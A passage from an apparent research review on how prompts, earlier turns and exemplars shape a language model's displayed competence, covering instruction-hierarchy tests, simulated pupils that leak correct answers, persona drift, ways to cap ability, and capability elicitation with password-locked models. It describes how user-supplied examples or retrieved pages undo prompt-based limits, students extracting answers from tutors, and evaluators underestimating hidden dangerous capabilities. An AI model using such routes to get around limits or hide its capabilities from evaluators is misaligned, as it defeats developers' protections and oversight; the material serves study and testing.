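The system message did not always help either. In tasks that involved calling tools or writing files, an operator's instruction sent first did 6 to 49 points worse in the system message than as labelled text in a user message. This happened with every model, with thinking on or off. The models' chat formats also put tool descriptions in the system message, so the cause may have been the extra text beside the instruction. In tasks about output format, which are closer to a limit on vocabulary, no model clearly did worse with the system message.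 This study therefore gives a tutor's developer no reason to move the limit out of the system message.

Most of these instructions were single lines with little surrounding text. For 50 of the tool and file scenarios, Laddha and colleagues also placed each instruction inside realistic text, such as an operator's prompt of about 200 words. The table shows how often models followed an operator's instruction over a conflicting one that came later.

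| Model | Instruction alone | In realistic text |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0% | 70.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 75.7% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, thinking off | 47.4% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking on | 9.7% | 26.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, thinking off | 4.1% | 19.8% |

Adding realistic text around the operator's instructions weakened most of the strongest ones and helped some of the weakest. The researchers can't say which feature of the text was responsible, since it made the prompt longer, turned the instruction into one sentence among many, and sometimes mentioned other documents or approvals. Still, a limit that works in a two-line test may be much weaker in a full prompt.

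### Earlier replies and current requests

The clearest separation of earlier replies from pressure comes from a test of formatting rules. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IHEval*, put a rule in the system message and varied what came after it. These are average scores for six models:

| Conversation | Score |
|---|---|
| Rule and question in one user message | 85.9 |
| Rule in the system message | 83.5 |
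| One earlier turn, consistent with the rule | 79.6 |
| Earlier reply breaks the rule | 68.9 |
| Earlier user message asks for a contrary format | 59.5 |
| Current user message asks for one too | 17.7 |

An extra turn that followed the rule lowered the score by 4 points, the combined effect of slightly more length and distance. One earlier reply that broke the rule lowered it by another 11. The largest drop by far, 42 points, came when the user's current message contradicted the rule. The experiments with scripted contrary turns showed that longer runs of replies that break the rule can have a much larger effect than a single one.

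The models could still follow the rule despite contrary instructions in the earlier turn. They scored 84.2 when the rule was in the current user message.

The small drop in scores from adding a consistent earlier turn may not occur in newer models. Liu, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on three small models in *IHDec*. When instructions didn't conflict, Qwen3-8B scored 84.8 in a single turn and 85.6 with an earlier turn, Qwen3-4B rose from 71.0 to 75.1, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed at about 66. All three still scored at most 31.3 when instructions conflicted.

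Liu and colleagues also estimated how much each speaker influenced a reply by removing that speaker's text and measuring the change in the model's predictions. They used a Llama model trained to put the system message first. When the model obeyed the system message in a single-turn conversation, that message usually had more influence than the user, but this was no longer true when the conversation included an earlier turn. The researchers describe a problem that grows as conversations continue, but two turns are weak evidence for that, and the user's influence may have risen partly because there was more user text to remove.

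Whether a model's own replies form a habit depends on the behaviour. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, held conversations of 20 alternating turns with three open models and checked each reply for refusals, flattery of the user's opinion or factual errors. They measured persistence as

$$\mathrm{Tr}(T)=P(\text{present next}\mid\text{present now})+P(\text{absent next}\mid\text{absent now})$$

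If each reply were independent of the one before, the probability that a refusal follows a refusal and the probability that a non-refusal follows a non-refusal would add up to 1. The sum was nearly 1.6. The equivalent sum for factual errors was only about 1.1. On one set of trivia questions, the model answered wrongly 44% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one.

Even that difference may overstate the tendency, because the researchers placed similar questions next to each other. A model that knows little about opera will miss several opera questions in a row regardless of its earlier answers. The persistence weakened when they shuffled the questions, which fits both explanations. Simulating a novice requires wrong answers to lead to more wrong answers, and that tendency seems slight for ordinary factual mistakes. Self-conditioning on a running total shows that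 it can be stronger when mistakes accumulate in one repetitive task.

### Simulated pupils and their teachers

Teachers question simulated pupils to find out what they think, so the role involves pressure from the other speaker. Xu and colleagues analysed 3,339 replies by simulated pupils in three lessons, using conversations with trainee and practising teachers. In the subtraction lesson, the pupil, Raphael, always takes the smaller digit from the larger one in each column, so he gets 351 for 325 − 74. If a teacher asks how many of 325 apples are left after taking away 30, he should say 315. In one example of competence leakage, he gave the correct answer, 295.

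The researchers repeated the teacher's questions from moments like this, with and without the earlier conversation. GPT-5.3-chat, which had produced the original leaks in the subtraction and science lessons, broke Raphael's profile in 70% to 90% of runs with the earlier conversation and in about 62% with the question alone. The 70% came from runs in which the model wrote new versions of the pupil's earlier replies, and another model adjusted the teacher's lines where they no longer made sense.

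The rates were lower in the science lesson, where the pupil believes he must test all five properties of a mystery powder to identify it. Sticking to an inefficient method may be easier for a model than getting a sum wrong, because it can follow the method and still reach the right answer.

Length is an unlikely cause of the higher rates. A subtraction conversation had about 38 pupil replies averaging 5 words and teacher turns averaging 12, or roughly 640 words in total. Annotators found 251 violations in 1,768 replies, so about six out of seven replies in the history were in role. If in-context examples always determined the model's level of ability, these replies should have preserved Raphael's misconception.

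Selection explains part of the puzzle, because Xu and colleagues used only cases that had already leaked after the same conversation. The newly written replies are probably the fairest comparison, and their leakage rate is only 8 points higher than the rate for the single question. The percentages could come from as few as 20 cases run three times each, which would make the gap five runs out of 60. The study therefore gives only weak evidence that conversation makes leakage more common, and no sign that a mostly in-role conversation makes it rarer.

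Many in-role replies are also weak evidence of ability. Raphael's profile allows him to solve 18 − 9 correctly and to say that he is writing something down, but a capable child could do both. If a model estimates the author's ability from the conversation, such replies hardly change the estimate, while a correct 295 changes it a great deal because Raphael's method would never produce it. The subtraction conversations contained more than five violations each on average, so many of the replayed histories probably included earlier leaks, a few of which could outweigh dozens of uninformative replies.

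A question from the teacher, such as "Would you like a hint?", invites the pupil to notice a mistake, and the model's trained default is to be helpful and correct. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model has to choose between keeping the misconception and responding well to the teacher. Examples of ignorance have to work against that default, while an accidental expert answer works with it. This asymmetry would also explain why turns that contradict the role can override an instruction so quickly, while turns that fit it do so little to preserve the instruction.

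More capable models generally leaked less, which is slightly surprising because the competence paradox suggests they would leak more. Reasoning did not reliably reduce leakage. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 leaked slightly less on single questions than it did without reasoning, but more in all three kinds of conversation. Reasoning had helped GPT-5.2 keep following instructions despite scripted contrary turns, but in a subtraction lesson, longer reasoning may also make a model more likely to work out the correct answer.

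Some of these differences could be due to scoring errors. Four language models judged whether each new reply broke the profile. The researchers told them that annotators had found a violation in the original reply, which could have made them more likely to find one in the new reply. The researchers also checked about 200 replies on which at least three judges agreed, and reached the same verdict as the judges on 81% of them.

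### Roles that fade without a contrary example

A history of in-role replies also fails to keep models in role during longer conversations with fictional characters. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight characters, including a vampire and the computer HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds. The users' lines came from a fixed list, so the two sides could not drift together as the Spanish tutor and student might have. The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points and asked the same test questions at each one.

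The characters' knowledge, style and consistency all declined, although the conversations fitted easily within the models' context windows. On a personality questionnaire, the models' answers became less like the character's and more like those the same models gave with no role. The history contained only the model's own attempts to play the character, with no scripted counterexamples.

The decline was steeper when users asked for practical help, such as a recipe or a travel plan, than when they asked the characters about themselves. This suggests that pressure from the user played a part, since someone who asks a vampire for a recipe mainly wants a useful answer. But the two kinds of question also leave different examples in the conversation. A recipe may show very little of the vampire's personality compared with a reply about its past, so later replies had less of it to imitate.

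None of the characters were described as less able, but playing them still made the models' answers to general requests worse at first. In conversations about the characters themselves, the quality of these answers gradually rose to the level of the model with no role. The share of the limit undone therefore moved towards 1 without an expert exemplar in the prompt.

Some roles persist, at least in part. *Drift No More?* (2025) tracked how far models playing users diverged from a reference model over several turns. The divergence tended to level off, and ratings of how well the replies fitted the assigned profile held steady or rose slightly. Targeted interventions during the conversation lowered the level at which the divergence settled but did not eliminate it. A limit on ability might likewise settle partway between the role and the default. Researchers could measure where it settles by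 asking a simulated novice the same set of questions at ten points in a long lesson, as Luz de Araujo and colleagues did with their characters.

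## Building and testing a limited deployment

Developers limit a model's ability for two purposes. A fidelity limit makes a character believable, such as a simulated pupil for trainee teachers or a chess opponent of club strength. A protective limit keeps users from a capability, as when a homework tutor must withhold finished answers. A sentence in a system message could set either kind of limit, but it is much better suited to fidelity than to protection.

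### What a role prompt can establish

A developer who relies on a role prompt is assuming something like this:

1. With the role prompt, the model answers fewer questions correctly in tests.
2. It will do about as badly in real conversations.
3. If it does badly in real conversations, users cannot get better answers out of it.
4. The deployment is therefore limited.

The claim about tests holds for some models and roles, but it barely holds, if at all, for the six in Balog and Bakken's fifth-grader pilot.

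Test results are a less reliable guide to real conversations. Many tests consist of single questions, whereas a trainee teacher gives hints, works an example and asks again. In the replays by Xu and colleagues, four of the five model configurations broke the pupil's profile least often when given only the question. Single-question tests therefore probably overstate how well a model keeps to the profile.

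The claim that users cannot get better answers is false if the limit consists only of a prompt. The prompt leaves the model's weights as they were, and users write part of the text that the model responds to. Let *A*(*c*) be the model's displayed competence in context *c*, *t* the intended level, and *U* the set of all contexts that users can create. The two purposes then require different things:

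$$\text{fidelity:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{c\,\sim\,\text{ordinary use}}\,[A(c)]\approx t\qquad\qquad \text{protection:}\quad \max_{c\in U}A(c)\le t$$

Fidelity depends on the model's average behavior across ordinary conversations, while protection depends on its worst case. If the model exceeds its role's limits in 1% of conversations, a trainee teacher may never notice. But someone who wants that to happen and starts 100 separate conversations has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

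Trainee teachers also have no reason to break the role. Some improvement is realistic, since a child who has just seen five correct sums may learn from them. A fidelity limit also requires the right kinds of mistakes, and an average score can't show whether the model makes them. With a protective limit, any improvement past the intended level is a failure, whatever caused it.

A protective limit that sometimes fails can still be worth having when little is at stake, because it deters casual users. But *U* also includes people who try hard to get around it. *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (2026) reports that even models trained for tutoring often gave answers to students who set out to extract them.

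### Labels on earlier turns

Repeating an instruction before every turn is a natural response to drift in long conversations. *Retcon* (Kogan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) refines this approach. Before each of the model's earlier replies, the program inserts an instruction to write at the level that a separate scoring model measured for that reply. Before the new reply, it inserts an instruction to write at the level the developer wants.

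Suppose a tutor for beginners has slipped from A1 into C1 English. In an ordinary history, the C1 text follows an A1 instruction, which suggests that the instruction can be ignored. The rewritten history puts a C1 instruction before the C1 text and an A1 instruction before the next reply, so the slip becomes an example of the tutor following an instruction.

The researchers wrote 20 conversations of 20 turns at mixed levels, using ten as examples and ten for testing. An older Gemini model continued each test conversation from every point, twice at each of the six CEFR levels, which gave 2,520 replies per condition. The error is the difference between the requested and measured levels.

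| Prompt | Mean squared error | Square root, in levels |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction before the new reply only | 1.621 | 1.27 |
| Labels on the current conversation | 0.821 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary examples, best result | 0.659 | 0.81 |
| Labels plus example conversations, best result | 0.544 | 0.74 |

Any earlier turn could match only one of the six requested levels, so the test did include history that conflicted with the requested level. But it covered only one model and one skill. The same model also labelled the turns and scored the replies, so some of the gain may come from matching how that model scores. A reply can also match its level without helping a learner much, as in a conversation about a campfire where the whole A1 reply was "Dark?"

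A developer could label expert examples that a user pastes in, but Kogan and colleagues tested neither this nor limits on correctness. For fractions, the scoring model would have to judge a pupil's level from individual sums, which give much less evidence than a paragraph of English. The method does not hold the model to one level, because the labels show it how to write at every other level on request.

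### Prediction in place of role-play

Jiang and colleagues drop the role and ask the model to predict what a particular student will do. Their system, HACHIMI-II, summarises the student's earlier answers, infers how the student will handle the current question, and turns that inference into fixed constraints on the reply. It then writes the reply and tries again if it breaks a constraint.

One question was about the average speed of someone who walks 300 metres at 10 metres a minute and returns at 15. The correct answer is 12, because the 600-metre trip takes 50 minutes. The system predicted that the student would average the two speeds, and answered 12.5. The real student also got the question wrong, while all three role-based methods answered 12.

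The last two columns below give the average gap between real and simulated students' accuracy, after ranking each group from weakest to strongest.

| Test | Real mean | HACHIMI-II mean | Gap, HACHIMI-II | Gap, best role-based method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-grade maths | 0.831 | 0.828 | 0.039 | 0.327 |
| Multiple-choice maths | 0.574 | 0.593 | 0.046 | 0.119 |
| Brazilian science exam | 0.394 | 0.384 | 0.169 | 0.409 |

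On the science exam, the means differ by only 0.01 but the gap is 0.169, so the simulated students' scores must have had the wrong spread. The results are otherwise strong, and the researchers attribute them mainly to the inference about each question.

The constraints might catch an expert answer prompted by a user's examples, but the study does not test this. Adding correct sums to the student's history should raise the predicted ability, which is right only if the student wrote them. The method is a poor safeguard because the model predicts a student's mistakes using the knowledge that the limit is supposed to withhold.

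### Less text to consult

Balog and Bakken's simulator limits the information the model receives instead of asking the model to ignore it. The model first reads a passage and writes down a few facts. The program then removes the passage, and the model answers from those facts alone. The researchers allowed four facts per passage, based on estimates of human working memory, or two facts per question when the model could search the passage for each answer.

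These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B. The last column shows how well the simulated pupils' difficulties matched the real ones, question by question.

| Method | Gap from pupils' mean | Divergence from pupils' scores | Rank correlation of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role alone | 0.279 | 0.679 | 0.179 |
| Four facts per passage | 0.037 | 0.093 | 0.297 |
| Two facts per question | 0.238 | 0.475 | 0.304 |
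| Role alone, with random errors added | 0.001 | 0.102 | 0.065 |
| Random guessing | 0.309 | 0.518 | 0.319 |

Giving the simulator four facts per passage brought its scores close to the pupils', but randomly changing correct answers to wrong ones did almost as well. The simulator was much better than these random changes at finding the difficult questions, yet no better than guessing on this measure. Keeping four random facts from a list of twelve worked about as well as letting the model choose the four most important, so the benefit comes mainly from the number of facts.

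The study included no user-supplied examples or documents. A user who pasted the passage into the second stage would presumably undo the limit. A developer could prevent this by sending everything users supply through the first stage, but as Balog and Bakken acknowledge, the model would still use its general knowledge to answer. The bottleneck can therefore withhold a fact that exists only in the passage and did not reach the second stage, but not one the model learned in training.

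### A strong and a weak model combined

Before it writes each token, a language model gives every candidate a score, called a logit, which it converts into a probability. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PS²*, control ability by mixing the logits of a strong model and a deliberately weak one:

$$z(p)=(1-p)\,z^{\text{weak}}+p\,z^{\text{strong}}$$

At *p* = 0 the weak model answers alone, and at *p* = 1 the strong one does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only 11/12 and 3/7 are possible answers to the fraction question and that each is a single token. The strong model scores 11/12 above 3/7 by 4 points, and the weak model scores 3/7 above 11/12 by 2 points. At *p* = 0.5 the mixture favours 11/12 by 1 point, which gives a 73% chance of the correct answer. At *p* = 0.2 it favours 3/7 by 0.8 points, and the chance falls to 31%.

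The researchers trained the weak model, a Llama with 1 billion parameters, on wrong solutions written by GPT-4o. Some of these solutions contained conceptual errors, and others contained mistakes in carrying out a step. To match a real group's score, they tried several ratios on the same questions and kept the one that came closest.

They also offer a proof that raising *p* brings the mixture closer to the strong model. The conclusion is correct, but the proof has a sign error that makes the divergence between the mixture and the strong model appear to grow. The derivative of that divergence with respect to *p* is −(1 − *p*) times the variance of the difference between the two models' logits, so the divergence shrinks as *p* rises. The calibration matters because more similar word choices do not guarantee more correct answers.

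On multiple-choice maths, the simulated students stayed in the right order of ability whether the researchers divided them into three, five or seven levels. Prompted students were sometimes out of order, and with one kind of prompt the lowest level scored highest. When the strong model had 3 billion parameters, the mixture's estimates of question difficulty correlated with real difficulty at 0.44, compared with 0.38 for the best prompt. However, a prompt did better by the same measure on one set of science questions.

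A user can't change *p* by typing, which is a clear advantage over a role. But both models receive the user's examples. If five correct sums moved the weak model from favouring 3/7 by 2 to favouring neither answer, the mixture at *p* = 0.2 would favour 11/12 by 0.8, and accuracy would rise from 31% to 69%. Liu and colleagues did not test the effect of such examples or of retrieved documents. A developer who needs protection would do better to serve the weak model alone, which at least removes the strong model's influence.

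### Training on real learners

Fine-tuning on records of real people can teach a model which mistakes they make. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in two stages. The first uses pooled records from many learners, such as 100,000 records from 100 chess players. The second continues training on one learner's records, about 1,000 for a chess player but only 73 for a student of English. This produces a separate adapter, a small set of added weights, for each learner.

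The researchers scored fidelity by how well the model matched the learner's moves, errors in writing, or answers. They scored responsiveness by how often the model corrected a mistake after reading a tutor's guidance.

| Measure and model | Chess | English writing | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity, StudentSim | 0.515 | 0.562 | 0.638 |
| Fidelity, GPT-5.4 with a prompt | 0.232 | 0.514 | 0.612 |
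| Responsiveness, StudentSim | 0.907 | 0.642 | 0.918 |
| Responsiveness, GPT-5.4 with a prompt | 0.719 | 0.595 | 0.710 |

The chess comparison overstates StudentSim's advantage over GPT-5.4, because StudentSim's prompt included the five most likely moves according to Maia2, a program that predicts human play, and GPT-5.4's did not. Maia2 alone scored 0.454, so the personal training added about 6 points to what StudentSim could have scored by copying Maia2's first choice. In maths, the advantage in fidelity was under 3 points.

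The simulator is designed to become more competent when given expert guidance. In one position, a player had pushed a pawn and missed a winning queen check. The tutor's questions hinted at a check from the queenside without naming the square, and the simulator found the check. In some other cases, the guidance stated the best move.

A responsiveness of 0.91 may be too high for a believable player. The measure rewards the chess engine's preferred move, whether or not the real player would have found it after the same hint. A language model wrote the chess guidance afterwards, so the players never saw it.

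Yang and colleagues tested guidance only on the problem the simulator was solving. It is unknown whether solved examples of other problems would also raise the simulator's level. A model trained to accept correction is close to the opposite of what a developer wants for a protective limit. The model's small size limits it more reliably than its training does.

### Forgetting and relearning

Unlearning is meant to lower the model's ability itself. Song, Guo and Lin (2026), in *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, applied it to a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, using 2,074 multiple-choice questions about Python. They trained the model to favour plausible wrong answers on some questions while keeping its answers on others. On separate test questions, the original model scored about 85%. Accuracy fell to about 75% after unlearning on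 10% of the target-topic questions, and below 50% after unlearning on 40% or more.

Teaching the model again restored part of the lost accuracy, whether through the original questions and answers or through a dialogue with a stronger model acting as a coach. In one dialogue, the simulated student first said that a Python command hid an earlier error for security. After teaching, it correctly explained that the command links that error to the later one.

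After each round, the researchers fine-tuned the student model on the dialogue and asked the same question again, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a user only put correct examples or a Python manual in the prompt. The result would probably depend on the unlearning method, as it did for Peng and colleagues.

Song and colleagues say in their abstract that unlearning produced more novice-like answers than prompting did. But their results compare the unlearned model with the original model, and they list a comparison with prompting as future work. Training a model to prefer wrong answers may also hide knowledge without removing it. A developer who uses unlearning for protection would need to show that neither examples nor documents bring the knowledge back. If users can download the weights, the developer would also need to show that retraining doesn't.

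### Scoring a profile of skills

A pupil who is weak at fractions may be good at everything else, so a single accuracy figure can hide a failure. Apartsin, Sason and Aperstein (2026), in *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students*, describe each pupil by a list of skills, with *k*ᵢ = 1 for a skill the pupil has and 0 for one the pupil lacks. If *a*ᵢ is the model's accuracy on skill *i* and there are *K* skills, the root mean squared error and the controllability score are:

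$$\mathrm{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}(k_i-a_i)^2}\qquad\qquad C=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[k_ia_i+(1-k_i)(1-a_i)\big]$$

A perfect match gives an RMSE of 0 and a *C* of 1. *C* is 1 minus the average absolute error, so a single large miss affects the RMSE more than it affects *C*. The researchers emphasise the RMSE in their results and report no figures for *C*.

A fifth-grader who knows base-ten arithmetic and algebra but not fractions has the profile (1, 0, 1). If the model scores 0.90, 0.20 and 0.85, its errors are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.15, which gives an RMSE of √(0.0725/3), or 0.16, and a *C* of 0.85. A model that ignored the profile and answered everything correctly would have an RMSE of 0.58. Its *C* would still be 0.67 because it matches the profile on two of the three skills, so the RMSE shows the failure more clearly here.

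The researchers tested Claude, DeepSeek and GPT-4o on 100 four-option questions in each of two grades, covering every possible profile of four skills in grade 4 and three in grade 5. One prompt only instructed the model to answer correctly on some skills and make consistent mistakes on others. Another gave only examples of both behaviours, and a hybrid prompt combined the instructions and examples. The hybrid prompt had an RMSE of 0.08 in grade 4 and 0.12 in grade 5. The other two had RMSEs between 0.46 and 0.59, not far below the 0.65 that a model would average over the eight grade 5 profiles if it always answered correctly.

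The 0.08 figure is hard to reconcile with some of the detailed results. For one grade 4 profile, Claude scored 0.85 and 0.79 on the two skills it had to keep, which puts its RMSE at 0.13 or more. Still, this discrepancy is too small to explain the hybrid prompt's advantage. That advantage suggests that flawed examples can help limit a model when the instructions say exactly which skills are missing, even though a single flawed example made several models more accurate in Senthil Kumar and colleagues' experiment.

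Claude followed the profiles best. On skills it was supposed to lack, its accuracy was 7.6% of its normal level in grade 4 and 16.2% in grade 5. When GPT-4o was supposed to lack fraction skills, it still answered 38% of fraction questions correctly in grade 4 and 31% in grade 5. DeepSeek scored higher than Claude on every missing skill in grade 5. Accuracy on retained skills mostly held steady.

Both measures set the target for a missing skill at zero, but a pupil who knows nothing about fractions would guess a quarter of four-option questions correctly. Claude got none of the grade 4 fraction questions right when it was supposed to lack that skill, so it almost certainly recognised the correct option and avoided it. This may be acceptable in a simulated pupil, but it gives no protection, because a user who asks the question in several ways could notice which option the model never chooses.

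All the examples in this study agreed with the assigned profile. Apartsin and colleagues did not test what happens when a user gives correct fraction examples to a model playing a pupil who is not supposed to know fractions.

### A test sequence

A developer can run that missing test with the same measures. They should first ask the questions without any role, to establish the model's default accuracy, and then use the same questions in every condition. The results below, for the pupil who lacks only fractions, are invented.

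| Condition | Base-ten | Fractions | Algebra | RMSE | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single questions | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.85 |
| After a 30-turn lesson | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.78 |
| After irrelevant text | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| After five correct fraction sums | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| With a retrieved page on fractions | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.72 |

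**Single questions** show whether the limit has any effect. If accuracy on fractions stays near the default, the later tests have no limit to measure. The developer should also check that the model makes the intended mistakes, such as answering 3/7 for 2/3 + 1/4.

The next tests use **long dialogues** with hints, corrections and requests to explain. Replaying a fixed conversation makes models easy to compare, but letting the tested model write its own replies is closer to real use. The developer should ask the test questions at several points, each time in a separate copy of the conversation, so that the test does not affect the lesson.

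**Correct exemplars** should be compared with the irrelevant text, at about the same length, as a control. If default accuracy on fractions is 0.95, the five sums undo 0.67 of the limit and the irrelevant text undoes 0.13, so most of the effect comes from the sums. The developer should also vary who appears to have written the exemplars. A rise in accuracy may be reasonable after the pupil's own correct answers, but it is harder to justify after a stranger's answers in a pasted worksheet.

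Some retrieved pages should contain invented facts, because a correct answer about those facts shows that the model used the page. The prompt should state whether the pupil has read the page.

For a fidelity limit, these averages may be enough, along with teachers' judgement of how much leakage they can tolerate. For a protective limit, the developer has to look for the highest score in any condition and let testers write their own examples and documents. Even after 300 attempts without a leak, the developer can conclude only that the leak rate for attempts of that kind is probably below 1%. If one prompt reliably restores the capability, rewording the role is a weak remedy. The developer would do better to use a model that lacks the capability or to keep the sensitive information where the model can't access it.

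## What an evaluation score shows when context sets competence

A developer who limits a model wants to know how well it performs under the limit, while an evaluator advising on its release usually wants to know how well it can perform at best. Both rely on test scores, but every score comes from a particular context, and the model may perform best in a context nobody has tested.

Let *A*(*c*) again be a model's displayed competence in context *c*, *R* the set of contexts that count as fair, and *c*₁ to *c*ₙ the ones an evaluator has tried. Then

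$$\max_{i\le n}A(c_i)\;\le\;\max_{c\in R}A(c)$$

where the right side is the model's capability. A high score shows that the model is at least that capable. A low score sets no upper limit, because accuracy could be much higher in a context the evaluator has not tried.

The set *R* has to exclude prompts that supply the skill itself. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of translating single words from French. A prompt that tells the model to imitate a professional translator is fair, but one that contains a French-English dictionary is not.

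Luck can also inflate the best score. Suppose 20 prompts all give a true accuracy of 60%, and the evaluator tests each on its own 100 questions. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 69% on average. The evaluator can avoid this by using one set of questions to choose the prompt and another to measure its accuracy.

Evaluators can reasonably object that they go beyond a single prompt and work on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or fine-tuning to bring out a model's full capability. If the score stays low after that, they may say, it is good enough for a practical decision. The objection is partly right. Suppose an evaluator starts with even odds that a model has a dangerous skill. If a plain prompt would miss the skill 40% of the time, a low score still leaves a 29% chance that the model has it. If thorough elicitation would miss it only 5% of the time, the chance falls to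 about 5%.

But the evaluator has to know how often elicitation misses a skill, and can measure that only on models whose skills are already known. The acceptable risk also depends on the decision. A school loses little if it underestimates a tutoring model, but Greenblatt and colleagues warn that developers who underestimate a dangerous capability could make catastrophic deployment decisions.

### Exemplars in test prompts

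Many benchmarks put solved questions before each test question, which is called few-shot prompting. A zero-shot prompt has none. This choice can change a score a lot. In *LogicDiff* (2026), a language model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right solved 22.0% of GSM8K maths problems with no examples and 70.0% with eight. Some of the increase may come from raising the limit on answer length from 256 to 512 tokens. But with eight examples the model solved 29 of 30 problems that it had missed without them, so the zero-shot score understated what it could do. A new method for improving the model's reasoning added 38.7 points to the zero-shot score but nothing to the eight-example score.

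Examples can also change which model looks best. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report from the Russian company Yandex, compares base models, which have had no post-training. The table shows the percentage of problems from the LiveCodeBench programming test that each model solved in one attempt.

| Model | One worked example | No example |
|---|---|---|
| Yandex's own model | 50.5 | 60.4 |
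| Qwen3.5-35B | 50.4 | 51.9 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 50.4 | 34.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.1 | close to 0 |

The top three models score within 0.1 points of each other with one worked example and up to 26 points apart without it. Yandex also made the models' word choices more random in the tests without examples, so the missing example may not explain the whole difference. Still, DeepSeek's model scored close to zero in every zero-shot setting Yandex tried, and an evaluator who used only those settings might have concluded that it could hardly program.

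Some of these gains have little to do with skill. Examples show a model how to present its answer, and a marking program may reject correct answers in the wrong format. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, marked the same solutions from Qwen2.5-7B in two ways. With one example in the prompt, the model scored 3.0% when a program searched for the dataset's answer notation, and 86.9% when they used a follow-up prompt to get the final number.

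Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, found a similar fault in the program that scored five models on sorting news articles. After they fixed it, the best number of examples still ranged from zero to eight, depending on the model. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.53 with no examples, 0.87 with two and 0.55 with eight. The test had only 200 articles. One or two examples can't cover all four news categories, so they may have biased the models towards the ones they covered.

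In other cases, examples help a model use what it has already inferred. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, gave models a random walk through a hidden grid with a fruit at each point, so consecutive words were neighbours on the grid. The models then had to name the fruit two steps to the right of a given one. Earlier research had reported that models fail this task. Matsutani's team added up to 32 demonstrations from other grids, with the fruits in different places, and accuracy rose in all nine models tested.

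The researchers could read the layout of the grid from the internal activity of three Qwen models about equally well with and without demonstrations. Erasing that information hurt performance more when the prompt contained demonstrations. Without demonstrations, the models had apparently built a map of the grid but made little use of it. The demonstrations may also have clarified the question, but they did not improve the map.

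An agent's transcript adds examples that no evaluator chose. Because errors in the context tend to lead to more errors, one early mistake can lower the score for a whole task. Separate attempts help because each starts without the others' failures. Several attempts can raise scores even on ordinary programming problems. Yandex's model solved 60.4% of the LiveCodeBench problems in one attempt and 82.9% in at least one of eight attempts.

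Test prompts can also assign roles. Basil and colleagues' standard prompt, for example, called the model very intelligent. A description of the user may also matter. Greenblatt and colleagues cite 2022 research by Perez and colleagues in which some models gave worse answers to people who introduced themselves as uneducated.

### Worked examples and reasoning models

Reasoning models often do worse when the prompt includes examples. DeepSeek wrote in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that "few-shot prompting consistently degrades" its reasoning model's performance, and advised users to describe the problem directly and specify the format of the answer.

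Poor examples could have caused the decline, since many benchmark examples date from when models were weaker. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested this with high-quality solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. For each test question, they retrieved the most similar solved problems from a collection of 114,000 and gave them to five reasoning models. On the 2025 AIME maths competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond's science questions fell less, by 4% to 8% with three examples.

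The researchers' explanation is that models copied steps from a similar-looking problem and failed to pick out the strategy that would have helped. One of their illustrations of copying is unconvincing because the copied idea is also correct for the new problem. The new problem was about arranging the digits 1 to 8 to make a number divisible by 22, and the model took from the example the idea of two groups of digits that each add up to 18.

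The examples did help when the researchers changed how the models used them. The model first compared the two problems and wrote down what might carry over, then solved the new problem without seeing the original solution. This raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on the competition from 34.0% to 48.0%. A low score with examples in the prompt may therefore reflect how the model used them.

More recent results are mixed. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5 compared pairs of research ideas, and including three examples changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point at each of three levels of reasoning. In *Absurd World* (2026), a test of reasoning in altered versions of the real world, a later version of DeepSeek-R1 fell from a perfect score to between 0.88 and 0.98 when the prompt included examples.

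Examples seem to help more with classification. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model sorted product reviews into five levels of sentiment. Its accuracy rose from 76.8% with no examples to 91.3% with 30, so few-shot prompting does not always harm DeepSeek-R1, despite DeepSeek's warning. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) reports typical gains of 1% to 3% for GPT-5.2 on text classification, and often more than 10% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

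One plausible reason is that the line between a four-star and a five-star review is partly a convention, which a model can learn from examples but can't deduce. A competition problem has a right answer that the model can work out without examples, so an example helps less and may mislead it.

The style of the examples also affects the score. Pushkin and colleagues tested Mathstral, a small model tuned for maths, on GSM8K. It scored 83.8% with no examples, at most 74.2% with examples from the dataset, and up to 83.6% with examples of its own solutions. The dataset's examples probably lowered its score because their style was unfamiliar. The general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B improved with the dataset's examples, from 67.3% to as much as 80.3%.

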